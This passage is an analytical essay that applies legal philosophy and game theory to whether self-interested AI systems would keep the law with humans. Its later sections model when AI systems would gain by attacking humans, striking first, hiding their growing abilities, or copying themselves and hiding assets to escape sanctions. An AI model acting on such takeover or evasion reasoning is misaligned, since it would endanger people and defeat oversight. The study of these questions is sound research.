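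Holmes called the law a deposit of a people's moral life and used the bad man only as an aid to studying it. He did not think that societies consist of bad men. His example shows that an agent without a conscience can live under a law that other people run. Kant needed the stronger claim that law can work even when the people running it have no conscience either.

### What judges need that other subjects do not

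*The Concept of Law* (1961), by the Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart, is probably the most widely read English-language book on legal philosophy of the twentieth century. Its chapter *The Foundations of a Legal System* gives two conditions that are together enough for a legal system to exist. First, most people must obey the system's valid rules, though they may do so from any motive, including fear and inertia. Second, officials must share a "rule of recognition", the test they use to decide which rules count as law. In the Britain of Hart's day, the test was whether the Queen in Parliament had enacted the rule.

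Officials have to treat this test as a standard for all of them and criticise colleagues who depart from it. If each judge followed it only for his own part and did not mind what the others did, citizens would eventually receive contradictory orders. Holmes's theory has trouble with judges, since a judge deciding a case cannot find out what the law is by predicting her own decision. Hart argues more generally in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules* that no combination of orders, threats, habits and obedience adds up to a rule.

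Hart did not require officials to be moral, so his account does not necessarily rule out a nation of devils. In a later chapter, *Laws and Morals*, he says people may willingly accept a legal system because they have calculated their long-term interest, care about others, follow tradition or want to do as everyone else does. Some may even continue to accept it after deciding that doing so is morally wrong. A devil could therefore be a proper judge if he expected to do better over his career by applying the common test and rebuking colleagues who ignored it. He would need the ability to follow a rule and hold others to it, and a lasting interest in the system's survival.

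Hart and Kant therefore agree more than they seem to, since both allow for a court whose judges act from self-interest. The remaining doubt is whether enough judges would still find honesty worthwhile when offered a very large bribe. Hart did think that penalties alone are not enough, because without a core of willing members there would be nobody to impose them. He saw the main purpose of sanctions as assuring those willing to obey that others will not take advantage of them.

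Lon Fuller, a Harvard legal philosopher and Hart's best-known opponent, asked more of law's subjects. In *The Morality of Law* (1964) he argued that anyone who sets out to govern by rules must assume that the subject is a responsible agent, meaning one who can understand rules, follow them and answer for breaking them. He based this on eight ways to fail at making law. A ruler may decide every case without any general rule, keep the rules secret or apply them to the past. The rules may be unintelligible, contradictory, impossible to obey or constantly changing, or officials may ignore them. These are failures only because subjects are supposed to read the rules and act on them.

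Fuller's distinction applies to software. A developer who alters an AI system's settings so that it stops sending spam is controlling the system as a fence controls cattle. If the developer instead announces that the system will lose a week of computing time if it sends spam, and the system takes this into account, the developer is governing it by a rule. Only the second method is law in the sense Hanson had in mind, and it is the only one humans can still use once they can no longer alter the system.

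How much Fuller's argument requires of law's subjects depends on what he meant by "responsible". He thought that bad law-making insults human dignity, which suggests that he had moral agents in mind. But his eight failures would also be failures for Holmes's bad man, who cannot avoid a penalty under a secret rule. Hart objected in a 1965 review that Fuller's principles only describe how to make rules effective, and that a poisoner also has principles for poisoning effectively. Hart seems right about this. Fuller's argument shows that the subjects of law must be able to understand a rule, act on it and bear the consequences of breaking it, but not that they must respect it.

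Understanding a rule may be harder than it looks, though. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, discusses an example that Fuller borrowed from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone asks a friend to show the children a game, and the friend teaches them to gamble with dice. The first person protests that he didn't mean that sort of game, although he may never have thought of dice when he asked. Cases that no legislator considered come up constantly in law, and people usually agree on the easy ones because they see what the rule is for. An agent with very foreign aims might not see the rule's purpose. As a subject, it could manage by studying past decisions and predicting what the courts would do, but as a judge it would have to extend the rules itself, in ways that others could anticipate.

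### How equal the parties must be

None of this helps if the agent is too strong for the court to control. Thomas Hobbes began his account of politics in *Leviathan* (1651) with the claim that people are roughly equal by nature, by which he meant that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by joining with others who face the same threat. Even the strongest person therefore has something to gain from an arrangement that protects everybody.

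Hobbes also held that there is no law without a common power. That power has to be far stronger than any individual it keeps in order. Humans can be equals and still have such a power because it consists of many ordinary people acting together. A police force can overpower any one citizen even though its officers are no stronger than other citizens. The arrangement fails if one agent, or a group that acts as one, can defeat the whole force.

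In *Laws and Morals*, Hart points out that even the strongest man loses his advantage when he sleeps. If some people were vastly stronger than others or never needed rest, they might gain much by aggression and little by restraint. The weak would then have to submit to the strong on whatever terms they could get. Several strongmen would emerge, each with his dependants, and sometimes fight each other. Fear of defeat might keep an uneasy peace between them, with rules for matters they did not think worth a war. Hart thought that relations between states had long been like this, since states differ enormously in strength and international law had not covered their vital interests.

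So great inequality need not lead to constant war. Artificial agents of comparable strength might keep a limited peace among themselves in this way, with humans depending on one or another of them. This would not count as keeping the peace as defined here, because no court would settle the largest conflicts.

David Hume considered a more extreme inequality in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He thought justice, by which he meant mainly respect for property, exists because it is useful, and he supported this by imagining conditions in which it would be useless. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would bother with ownership, just as nobody owns the air. If everyone cared for others as much as for themselves, nobody would need promises. Justice would also be useless after a shipwreck, when survivors may seize whatever will save them, and among ruffians,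 where an honest man can only arm himself. Beings who could each live and reproduce alone, and who had no dealings with one another, would have no use for justice either.

Hume then imagined a rational species living among humans, so weak in body and mind that it could not resist or make humans feel its resentment, whatever they did to it. He thought that humans ought to treat such creatures gently out of humanity, but that justice would not restrain humans in dealing with them. The creatures could have no property, and would keep their possessions only by human permission. He added that society "supposes a degree of equality", so the creatures and their masters would not form a society.

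The case is uncomfortable when humans are the weaker species. By Hume's reasoning, machines that humans could not hurt at all would have no use for human property rights, and humans would keep their savings only as long as the machines had goodwill towards them. That supports Chalmers's worry about incentives. But Hume's condition is strict, and his own examples suggest that the strong easily imagine it holds. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over American Indians had tempted them to think they were in this position and to throw off all restraints of justice. He also wrote that men everywhere, if united, were strong enough to keep women in something like slavery, but that women could commonly break up the alliance. A weak group is not in the position of Hume's creatures if it can divide the strong or still do them some damage, as humans could if they were able to cut the electricity to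 a data centre.

Kant came to a different conclusion about beings far above humans. In a footnote to *Perpetual Peace*, he imagined the most exalted mind he could think of short of God, the great Aeon. If the Aeon and a human each do their duty in their own posts, Kant saw no reason why the human should have only the duty to obey and the Aeon only the right to command. This claim about what the Aeon owes humans would move an Aeon that cared about duty, but one that resembled Kant's devils would need to have something to lose. His argument that selfish beings can live under law therefore does not apply to a being that has nothing to fear from the others.

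### Hart's five facts

Hart brought most of these conditions together in *Laws and Morals*. He assumed that people form societies to survive, since the study of law concerns groups that want to go on living. He listed five facts about humans and their surroundings that explain why any workable legal system contains certain rules. The last two columns of the table extend his reasoning to machines, which he did not discuss.

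| Fact about humans | What it supports | How an artificial agent might differ | What happens to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability: people can injure and kill one another | Limits on violence | Backups make the loss of one machine a small matter | Changes: it must protect data, computing power and freedom to act. It fails as a restraint if others can harm nothing the agent cares about |
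| Approximate equality: nobody can dominate the rest alone for long | Mutual restraint, and penalties that work | One agent, or many copies acting together, may outmatch everyone else and need no sleep | Survives among equals, but fails where no coalition can overpower the agent |
| Limited altruism: people are neither angels nor devils | Rules of restraint, which angels would not need and devils would not keep | It may care about nobody, or accept any loss to reach its goal | Survives without kindness if the agent counts costs, but fails if no cost matters to it |
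| Limited resources: food, clothes and shelter are scarce | Property, and also sale and promises once people divide up their work | It needs no food or farmland | Survives with other goods, such as chips and electricity |
| Limited understanding and strength of will: some people give in to temptation | Organised detection and punishment | It may foresee consequences well and never act on impulse | Changes: it will commit fewer rash offences, but penalties must still deter those that would pay |

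Hart had tried out the first and fourth facts in his 1958 article by imagining people with impenetrable shells, like giant land crabs, who drew their food from the air through an internal chemical process. They could not wound or starve one another, so they would not need rules against violence and theft as we do.

If everyone had a shell, the rule against violence would disappear because no one would need it. A population in which only some people had shells would be worse off. Those without shells would still need the rule, but those with shells would get nothing in return for obeying it, and a court could not force them to obey by threatening their bodies. Humans who shared a world with well-protected machines would be in this second situation. So it matters whether the loss of one of Hart's facts removes the need for a rule or the means of enforcing it. A law against stealing bread doesn't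 need to cover an agent that eats nothing, but an agent that no court can overpower may still have plenty of reasons to steal.

Even then the court might have some power. An armoured person might want help with a building or like to hear other people's music. Others can refuse to deal with him if he breaks his word, so promises still have a point, and exclusion works as a penalty. An AI system that keeps backups but rents its servers is in much the same position, since their owner can end the lease. The court loses this power if the system owns a secure power supply and chip factory and wants nothing that anyone else can provide. The system then resembles Hume's self-sufficient beings, except that it may still want to take what others have.

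Hart's claim that mutual restraint would be impossible among devils only appears to contradict Kant, because the two describe different devils. Hart's are ready to destroy others "reckless of the cost to themselves", while Kant's want to preserve themselves and need laws to do so. A penalty can influence only Kant's. The greater danger from an artificial agent is therefore a goal for which it would accept any loss, rather than a lack of kindness. Survival also needs a broader meaning here than Hart gave it, because an agent might not mind its own deletion if its goal still went forward. A court could still restrain such an agent by threatening resources that the goal required.

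In his fifth fact, Hart supposed that most people benefit from the rules in the long run and that many offenders are short-sighted or weak-willed. A more intelligent agent would make fewer such mistakes, but it would also be better at noticing when cheating would actually benefit it, and would offend mostly on those occasions. Greater intelligence therefore makes an agent more law-abiding only to the extent that the law already makes obedience worthwhile.

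Hart mentions another fact only in the 1958 article, but it belongs beside the five. Social and legal life depends on people changing slowly enough for others to recognise them over long periods. Courts need this to collect a debt or punish the person who committed a crime. Software can change much faster. If an agent signs a loan, makes four copies of itself and then merges two of them with another system, somebody has to decide which of the resulting agents owes the money. Law already handles something similar when companies split or merge, so registers and rules of succession may solve the problem. But the registers would have to be hard to evade, and none of the five facts guarantees that.

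### Whether the list applies only to humans

An obvious objection is that Hart was describing human law. All his examples come from human societies, and he called his five facts truisms about people and the world they live in. He also said repeatedly that these facts might have been different. A list of conditions under which humans need courts might therefore not apply to other minds at all. Chalmers made the same complaint about Hanson's use of human history.

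Hart's argument can be applied to any agents whose aims and weaknesses are known well enough. He argued from an aim and a set of facts to the rules that anyone with that aim would have reason to want, rather than from the observation that every society has such rules. People wish to live, and other people can kill them, so they have reason to want limits on violence. If either the wish or the danger goes away, so does the reason, as with the land crabs. Hart called rules of this sort a "natural necessity", meaning that they are necessary as long as humans and their world keep their main features. When the facts change, we can check whether the aim and the danger behind each rule are still present.

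Hart's argument is good but incomplete. He distinguished reasons for having rules from causes that make a legal system possible. Psychologists might discover, for example, that no system of law can take hold unless parents feed and raise young children in a certain way. That would be a cause, and nobody could find it by thinking about aims. An artificial agent might have every trait on Hart's list and still lack a cause like this, perhaps a habit of obedience that most humans acquire before they can calculate anything. We can use his argument to work out which rules artificial agents would have reason to want, but finding out whether they would keep those rules depends partly on observation.

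Hart's reasoning also supports Hanson. In the 1958 article, Hart rejected the older view that law rests on shared aims beyond survival, such as knowledge or justice, because he thought people's purposes conflict too much. If human law works among people who share little except a wish to survive, then differences in ultimate values alone are not enough to make it fail.

Law that keeps the peace among artificial agents need not protect humans, however. Hart stressed that a legal system has to benefit some of its members but not all. Slave-owning societies had law, and the owners could treat one another scrupulously while the slaves had no protection from violence or theft. The slaves were vulnerable, needed food, understood threats and could keep promises. Those traits are all that law requires to restrain an agent, but they do not oblige a court to protect it.

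### Which traits they share and which they dispute

All these writers assume an agent that can understand a rule, foresee at least roughly what will follow from breaking it, and act accordingly. Kant's devils must be able to reason, Holmes's bad man makes predictions, and Fuller bases his whole account on this ability. They also assume that the agent has something at stake over time that others can take or withhold. Kant and Hart call it self-preservation, while Holmes speaks of money and liberty. Fuller says the least about it, but an agent that has to answer for its failures must have something to lose. The agent also needs a lasting identity, since courts cannot punish or repay an agent they cannot find again, though only Hart says so.

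None of these philosophers shows that ordinary subjects need a conscience, though Fuller may have hoped they would have one. They disagree about what officials need. Kant thought a well-designed constitution could work without any goodwill. Hart thought officials must uphold common standards but could do so out of self-interest. Neither explained why self-interested judges would refuse a bribe larger than everything they could expect to earn honestly.

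The philosophers divide differently over strength. Hobbes, Hume and Hart all made rough equality a condition of law, Holmes assumed a public force that no subject could resist, and Kant's rule covers only those who can influence one another. They agree that somebody must be able to make the agent regret a breach. Rough equality between individuals is one way to secure that, but it may not be necessary. A very strong agent could still have reason to obey if the others together were stronger, or if it depended on them for something it could not seize. Hume's weak creatures had neither advantage, because they could not resist their masters, who could take whatever they wanted from them.

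## Models of when self-interest keeps the peace

The philosophers agree that somebody must be able to make an agent regret breaking the law, but they do not say how much regret is enough. Economists and political scientists have tried to work this out using models of agents that care only about their own gains and losses. These models suit very different minds because their agents need goals and some foresight but no conscience.

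### The price of an offence

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974). He assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources in other ways. On this view, criminals can have ordinary motives and differ from other people only in what they stand to gain or lose.

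The simplest case involves a risk-neutral agent, one that cares only about the average result. A one in ten chance of losing 100 matters to it exactly as much as a certain loss of 10. Such an agent obeys the law when

chance of detection × sanction > gain from the offence.

Suppose an offence brings in 100 and the police detect it 20% of the time. To deter it, the sanction has to exceed 500, since 0.2 × 500 = 100. "Sanction" here covers everything the offender loses on conviction, including the 100 if the court takes it back. If the court only took back the 100, the expected loss would be 20, which is too little to deter the offence.

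An agent with only 200 to lose is not deterred, however large the statutory fine, because its expected loss is at most 40. To deter it, the police would have to detect more than half of all such offences. Lawyers call a defendant like this judgment-proof. Becker pointed out that police cost money while a fine costs society almost nothing, so a government facing risk-neutral offenders could save money by catching very few of them and fining those heavily. Offenders' limited wealth restricts this saving. If the police detected only 1% of these offences, the court would have to take more than 10,000 from each convict, and few convicts have that much.

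How well a penalty deters also depends on the offender's attitude to risk. Becker cites studies of seven felonies in the United States in which a higher chance of conviction usually reduced crime more than an equal percentage increase in punishment. In his model, this means that offenders like risk. Training could give an artificial agent any attitude to risk, so penalties that work on humans could be far too weak or needlessly harsh for it.

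Software can also change each term of the rule.

| What the agent can do | Gain | Chance of detection | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy itself | Grows, because many copies can commit the same offence at once | Falls if investigators cannot link a copy to its maker, but rises if catching one exposes the rest | Falls to whatever the guilty copy holds, unless the court can reach the others |
| Hide its assets | Stays the same, but is easier to keep | Falls if the money was the main clue | Falls to what the court can find |
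| Not mind shutdown | Stays the same | May rise, because the agent has less reason to be careful | Deletion counts for nothing, but a fine still works if the agent needs money |

An agent that owns 1,000 and would have to pay 600 on conviction for the offence above has an expected loss of 120, so it obeys. Suppose it instead makes a copy, gives the copy 50, and collects the loot before anyone investigates. If the court can pursue only the copy, the expected loss falls to 10. Similarly, an agent that hides its loot and leaves only 50 within a court's reach would profit even if the police caught it every time.

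Copying can also make enforcement easier. If ten copies each commit the offence, and the police have an independent 20% chance of detecting each one, the chance that they catch at least one is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%. Under a rule that held every copy liable for what any of them did, catching one would expose them all to punishment. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) objects that punishing a whole model also punishes "innocent" instances, or running copies that did nothing wrong. It adds that deterrence may not carry over between instances, since each one starts from scratch. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a milder arrangement in which agents inherit a collective reputation from their creators, which makes it harder for them to escape a sanction by copying themselves.

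Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that fines or confinement would deter AI agents, because by default they do not value money or freedom. He is probably right about confinement. The doubt is weaker for fines, because an agent with almost any goal could use money to buy computing time. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists other possible sanctions, such as cancelling an agent's registration, barring it from certain activities or modifying it. It also says that the companies that build and use these agents may not want to include sanctions that could lose them business, a difficulty that Becker's rule leaves out.

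The threat of punishment deters an agent to the extent that conviction would leave it worse off than obeying the law. An AI system that expects its owner to delete it anyway has almost nothing to lose from conviction. Salib and Goldstein propose to give it more to lose by improving its prospects if it obeys.

### Attack or trade

The law now treats AI systems as property, a situation Salib and Goldstein call a state of nature. Humans and AI systems can each attack or ignore the other. A human attack includes switching the systems off or retraining them, and an AI attack is anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. Each cell below lists the AI systems' payoff first.

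| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI systems ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI systems get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave them alone, the systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better either way, and humans face the same choice. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could each have had 3,000 by holding back.

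The order of the figures matters more than their exact values, and it reflects several assumptions. A victor can use what the loser would have consumed, fighting destroys resources, striking first is better than defending, and a war that both sides start destroys the most. Salib and Goldstein also assume that an attacker aims for a permanent result, because an AI system that killed only the executive who tried to shut it down would face reprisals from many other people. They accept that other games might fit, including one in which each side attacks only if it expects the other to. They chose their game partly because it is the hardest to escape.

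An obvious remedy is a right not to be harmed, which would forbid humans to delete AI systems or change their goals without consent. Humans could still make the systems work almost entirely for human purposes, and the systems would choose between obeying and attacking. In Salib and Goldstein's example, when humans exploit the systems and the systems obey, the systems get 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The systems would get only 1,000 by attacking, and humans only 3,000 by ignoring the systems, so neither side has a reason to switch and there is peace. A small change in the figures ends it. If a surprise attack brings 3,999 instead of 5,000, then 3,999 is also the most the two sides can share when humans exploit and the systems obey. That is too little to give the systems the more than 1,000 they need to go on obeying and humans the more than 3,000 they need to prefer this arrangement.

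Even with the original figures, kinder humans would be in more danger, because AI systems that they left alone could gain 5,000 by attacking. The systems would also find the right hard to trust, because whatever it gives them comes out of what humans would otherwise have. They would expect humans to withdraw it as soon as doing so benefited humans, and so would have reason to strike first.

Rights to make contracts, own property and sue have a better chance of keeping the peace because trade makes both sides richer. In the example of the buyer and the seller, an honest sale is worth 3 to each. A court can't enforce a promise never to attack, but it can enforce each small exchange, and the parties can make another the next day. After 1,667 exchanges each side has earned 5,001, more than it would have gained from a surprise attack. The rights to own property and to sue are included because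 contracts are worth little without them.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade has this effect among humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. These findings fit the model, but they do not isolate self-interest as the cause. People who trade may also come to understand or like one another, which might not happen between two very different kinds of mind.

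### How much future the trade model needs

The figure of 1,667 leaves out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges, but that is true only of very patient agents. If an agent values each exchange at a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series of exchanges is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. For a less patient agent, no number of exchanges would be enough. If the two sides trade every day, the condition is fairly mild, since each must value a gain in a year's time at about 80% or more of the same gain today. If they trade once a year, each must discount the future by no more than 0.06% a year. *d* must also account for the chance that trade will stop, for example because humans no longer have anything to sell.

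The model also fixes an attacker's total payoff at 5,000 no matter when it attacks, so an attacker loses everything it earned by trading. A real attacker would probably keep those earnings. An appendix to the article shows how much this matters with a three-round game in which an honest exchange brings 4 and a surprise attack brings 10. Three exchanges bring 12, more than the 10 from attacking at once, but an agent that traded twice, kept the 8 and then attacked would have 18. If each side foresaw an attack in the third round, it would want to attack in the second, and by the same reasoning in the first.

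Peace therefore requires that there be no known last round, a condition that Salib and Goldstein accept for their main model. If attackers keep their earnings, peace also requires enough profitable trade still to come at every point. Past trade, however long and honest, would not protect humans once future trade with them was worth no more than an attack.

### Law as a signal

For most of their argument, Salib and Goldstein assume that law shapes what each side can do, because judges, police and even soldiers enforce it by default. They then drop that assumption. Each side now does best by trading if it expects the other to trade, and by attacking if it expects an attack, since a payoff of 1,000 is better than nothing. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the result depends on what each side expects.

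Law can still help here as a focal point, an outcome that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. Two friends who lose each other in a station may both go to the big clock, although nobody orders them to. Humans could publicly grant AI systems rights to show that they intend to trade. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting the rights early, while humans could still dominate the systems at little risk. Humans would be sacrificing that advantage, which makes their intention easier to believe.

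By their figures, when future trade is worth 5,001, an agent should trade only if it is at least 99.9% sure that the other side will too. At 6,000 it needs to be 50% sure, and at 10,000 only about 17%. The 1,667th exchange therefore makes peace possible, but peace is a reasonable bet only when each side expects much more trade than that.

### One player with moderate power

The model treats all AI systems as one player. Salib and Goldstein defend this by arguing that millions of copies with the same goal behave like a single decision-maker if they can coordinate, and that the first highly capable system might crowd out investment in others. The assumption may be accurate, but it limits the model to peace between AI systems and humans, so the model provides no evidence about whether AI systems with different goals would keep the peace among themselves. If the systems did differ, one might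 attack even if the rest were content to trade.

The argument also covers only systems of "moderate" power, which humans cannot reliably control but which would still risk something in a war and gain something from trade. Salib and Goldstein think this range is wide. Even a system better than humans at every task might pay them to maintain its servers if it was short of chips rather than energy, which humans also need. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not help with systems above this range. If the first systems considered for rights could already overpower humans easily, they conclude that humans would die whether or not the systems had rights.

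### Peace through fear of retaliation

Salib and Goldstein's first table can also be used to calculate something they did not: when fear of retaliation alone, without trade or courts, would make the two sides leave each other alone. Suppose the two sides play the game repeatedly. Each ignores the other until one attacks, and after that they fight in every round. Let *d* again be the value of the next round compared with this one.

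Lasting peace is worth 3,000/(1 − *d*) to each side. A surprise attack brings 5,000 now and 1,000 in every later round. Peace is at least as good when

3,000/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5,000 + 1,000*d*/(1 − *d*),

which simplifies to

*d* ≥ (5,000 − 3,000)/(5,000 − 1,000) = 0.5.

An agent that values the next round at least half as much as the current one would keep the peace. This threshold is the immediate gain from attacking rather than keeping the peace, divided by the difference in payoff between a successful surprise attack and permanent war.

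This condition is harder to meet than it looks, because *d* also includes the chance that the agent will still be there to play the next round. An AI system might care about the future as much as the present but think there is a 60% chance that its developer will replace it before the next round. If it cares only about what it can achieve itself, its *d* is 0.4 and it attacks. A system that expected its successor to pursue the same goal would have more reason not to attack.

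The calculation fails if the first attack leaves nobody able to retaliate. The attacker then gets 5,000 in every later round too, so 3,000 a round is never the better choice, however patient it is. If the chance that somebody survives who can fight back is *r*, the threshold becomes 0.5/*r*.

| Chance that somebody can retaliate | Patience needed for peace |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.63 |
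| 60% | 0.83 |
| 50% or less | No amount is enough |

In this table, patience discourages an agent from attacking when retaliation is likely and encourages it when retaliation is unlikely, because a patient agent gives more weight to both the losses from a long war and the lasting gains from victory. A system that plans centuries ahead is therefore safer for its neighbours than an impulsive one only if it cannot expect to win outright.

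Police or allied states could retaliate in the victim's place. Other AI systems could too if, as Assadi argues, they feared that they would be next.

### A shared standard for many punishers

In ordinary commerce, much of the punishment comes from other customers. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an interview about the article, Filan pointed out that people often trade in amounts too small to be worth a lawsuit, and that a company's fear for its reputation may protect them better than a court. Salib agreed that reputation matters but thought it works best in close communities whose members deal with one another repeatedly, and that trade among strangers needs to be backed by law.

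Hadfield and Weingast, a legal economist and a political scientist, showed in 2012 how a form of law could work without police. Their model has neither a state that punishes wrongdoers nor people with a taste for fairness, though most accounts of legal order assume one or the other. It consists of one seller, two buyers, and an institution that declares which acts are wrongful but cannot punish anyone.

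In a made-up example, a seller has two buyers, who each pay 10. Performing a contract properly costs the seller 6, so each honest sale earns the seller 4. Cheating one buyer saves the seller 6. If only that buyer stays away for the next round, the seller loses 4 and still gains overall. If both buyers stay away, the seller loses 8, so cheating is unprofitable as long as the seller values earnings in the next round at more than 75% of earnings in this one.

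A joint boycott is difficult because the buyers have different ideas of what counts as cheating. A factory that keeps no stock may regard a late delivery as a serious breach, while one with a full warehouse may hardly notice. Neither the seller nor the other buyer can see a buyer's reasoning, so nobody can predict what will cause a boycott. An institution, such as village elders, a merchant guild or a court, solves this by publicly declaring which acts are wrongful. Both buyers boycott the seller for those acts, and the seller knows in advance what to avoid.

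Each buyer in a boycott still gives up a purchase it wanted, and gains nothing directly by punishing a wrong to somebody else. Hadfield and Weingast argue that a buyer joins anyway because of what the others would infer if it refused. If it keeps buying, the other buyer and the seller conclude that it no longer finds the standard worth supporting. They stop expecting joint boycotts, so both buyers lose their protection. This gives buyers enough reason to join only if the standard agrees fairly often with each buyer's own judgement and each thinks the other is likely to join. Buyers will accept a standard that agrees with them less often when cheating is common or when they are patient.

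The standard therefore has to suit everyone needed to enforce it. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that it should be general, stable, impersonal and open to new kinds of complaint. Fuller valued several of the same features because governing this way treats subjects as responsible agents. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, these features keep self-interested punishers willing to punish.

This is encouraging for very different minds, because the buyers can keep disagreeing about what cheating is as long as they can predict the public verdict and find it useful often enough. But humans would have influence over the standard only if a boycott needed them. If a dozen AI systems could ruin a cheat without human help, they could maintain a standard that ignored harm to humans, which would keep the peace among the agents but not with humans. A boycott also wouldn't stop an agent that can take what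 it wants by force. And Hadfield and Weingast prove only that such an order can last once the parties expect it, leaving open how they would come to expect it.

Some proposals for AI agents already use this form of punishment. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests cancelling the registration of an agent that breaks the rules, which would shut it out of the protected economy, and perhaps letting others seize its assets. Medieval courts could similarly declare a person an outlaw, whom anyone could then legally harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a milder penalty. Once somebody has verified a breach, each of the agent's trading partners would reduce its standing in proportion to the breach, and restore it after the agent had put things right. The paper also considers signals of disapproval from other agents, but says that their effect on later behaviour is unknown. Refusing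 to trade is the safer basis for a general rule because it does not depend on shame.

### When one side is about to become stronger

The models so far hold each side's strength fixed, but AI systems may become stronger very quickly. Political scientists have studied how such changes affect peace between states, which have no court that can enforce a verdict against them.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational states ever fight. War is destructive and risky, so under very broad conditions both sides would prefer some settlement to fighting. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which humans and AI systems each have a 50% chance of winning a war that destroys 20% of all resources. Each side can expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both do better under any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%.

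Fearon found essentially two reasons why rational states might still miss such a bargain. A state may know more about its own strength and resolve than its rival does, and may gain by exaggerating them. Or the two sides may be unable to trust each other to keep the bargain. Both reasons could apply to AI systems. Salib and Goldstein would deny these systems broad privacy rights because hidden abilities make war more likely. But full knowledge of each other's strength would not solve the problem of trust.

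Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced that problem to large and rapid shifts in power. A side that is strong now can secure a good outcome by fighting, so the weaker side has to promise it at least as much to keep the peace. But if the weaker side is about to become much stronger, it will later want to break the promise. The side that is strong now foresees this and fights while it still has the advantage.

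Suppose the world produces 100 in each of two years, and a war in the first year would destroy 20% of both years' output. Humans would win that war 75% of the time, so they can expect 0.75 × 160 = 120 from starting it, and the AI systems can expect 40. A settlement that gave humans 130 and the systems 70 would be better for both. But by the second year the systems will be much stronger, and humans would win only 10% of the time. Humans could then expect 0.1 × 80 = 8 from a war, so the systems need not give them more than about 8. Even if the systems hand over everything in the first year, humans end up with about 108, which is less than the 120 they can expect from attacking at once.

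Whether peace holds depends on how fast humans' chance of winning falls. If it fell from 75% to 50%, they could insist on 40 in the second year, and a total of 140 would be enough to keep them peaceful. In this example, they would stay peaceful unless their chance fell below 25% within the year.

In this case humans start the war, even though the AI systems would rather make a deal. A system that saw the attack coming would have reason to hide its growing abilities or strike first. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the same reasoning to governments, arguing that when one country gets close to building superhuman AI, this creates a significant risk that a rival will attack before it succeeds.

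Salib and Goldstein acknowledge the danger but think trade avoids it, because trade adds to what both sides have. This is partly right in the example. If humans could earn 15 in the second year from work that the systems needed and could not compel, the humans would expect 123 and keep the peace. Extra wealth would change nothing if humans could not hold on to it in the second year.

The two sides could also bargain over the shift in power. Salib and Goldstein suggest that AI systems with rights should also have duties, such as not improving their own abilities without human oversight and reporting how they use computing power. They add that penalties should depend on how much a violation helps a system escape control, even if the violation has harmed nobody yet. This follows from the deterrence rule, because no court could impose a sanction larger than the gain from a successful takeover,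 so the law has to punish the preparations. But Powell treats bargaining over the sources of power as another commitment problem, because whoever makes such a concession is also weaker in later negotiations.

Unlike a state, an artificial agent might be able to alter itself so that it would keep its promise even after becoming stronger. Humans would need to verify the alteration and make sure that no unaltered copy existed, but the models do not show that either is possible.

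### What the models assume about minds

None of these models requires agents to have a conscience, though Becker allowed for one by including a person's willingness to commit an illegal act among the things that affect how often they offend. The models do require other traits, and each leaves out something that matters for artificial agents.

| Model | What it assumes about minds | What it leaves out |
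|---|---|---|
| Becker's deterrence rule | The agent weighs likely gains against likely losses and minds what a court can do to it | Dishonest officials, and offences that destroy the court |
| Salib and Goldstein's trade game | Each side has lasting goals, wants more resources and can predict the other's reasoning | Disagreement within each side, and changes in strength during the game |
| Repeated play | Each agent cares about later rounds and recognises an attack when it happens | False alarms, and attackers who can change their identity |
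| Hadfield and Weingast's boycott | Each agent can predict a public verdict and benefits from the standard often enough | Violence, and agents that need no trading partners |
| Fearon and Powell on war | Each side acts as a unit and can foresee changes in power | Any authority able to enforce a bargain |

False alarms could be especially serious. If there is a 1% chance in each round that one side mistakes a harmless act for an attack, and every such mistake starts a permanent war, peace lasts about 100 rounds on average. Agents that think very fast might go through that many in an afternoon. Forgiving a first offence would make peace last longer, but it would also let a real attacker strike once without retaliation.

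All the models also assume that an agent acts on its calculation of self-interest, and current AI agents may not. In the simulated society studied in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), agents could read the sanctions against them, but most sanctioned agents committed another crime, after a median of one hour of game time.

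## Whether stronger agents would keep weaker ones under the law's protection

Artificial agents could meet every condition in these models and still leave humans outside the law. Like Hume's weak creatures, humans may one day be unable to punish a breach, and may also have nothing to sell.

Salib and Goldstein assume that AI systems will keep wanting human labour. Guive Assadi of Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories, tries to avoid that assumption. He expects AI systems eventually to do all the useful work and own most of the world's property, while humans live on income from land and shares. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a similar world in *Give AIs a stake in the future* and points out that human shareholdings, and any tax on AI systems, would be worth something only if today's laws survived. Assadi argues that those laws would survive because each AI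 system would fear for its own property.

### The fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi proposes letting AI systems earn wages, make contracts and own whatever a person can own. He starts by asking why anyone respects property. He treats secure property as a focal point, like the big clock in a station where people expect to find each other. People who expect to keep what they earn will work and invest. They don't need to like one another, share values or even trade directly.

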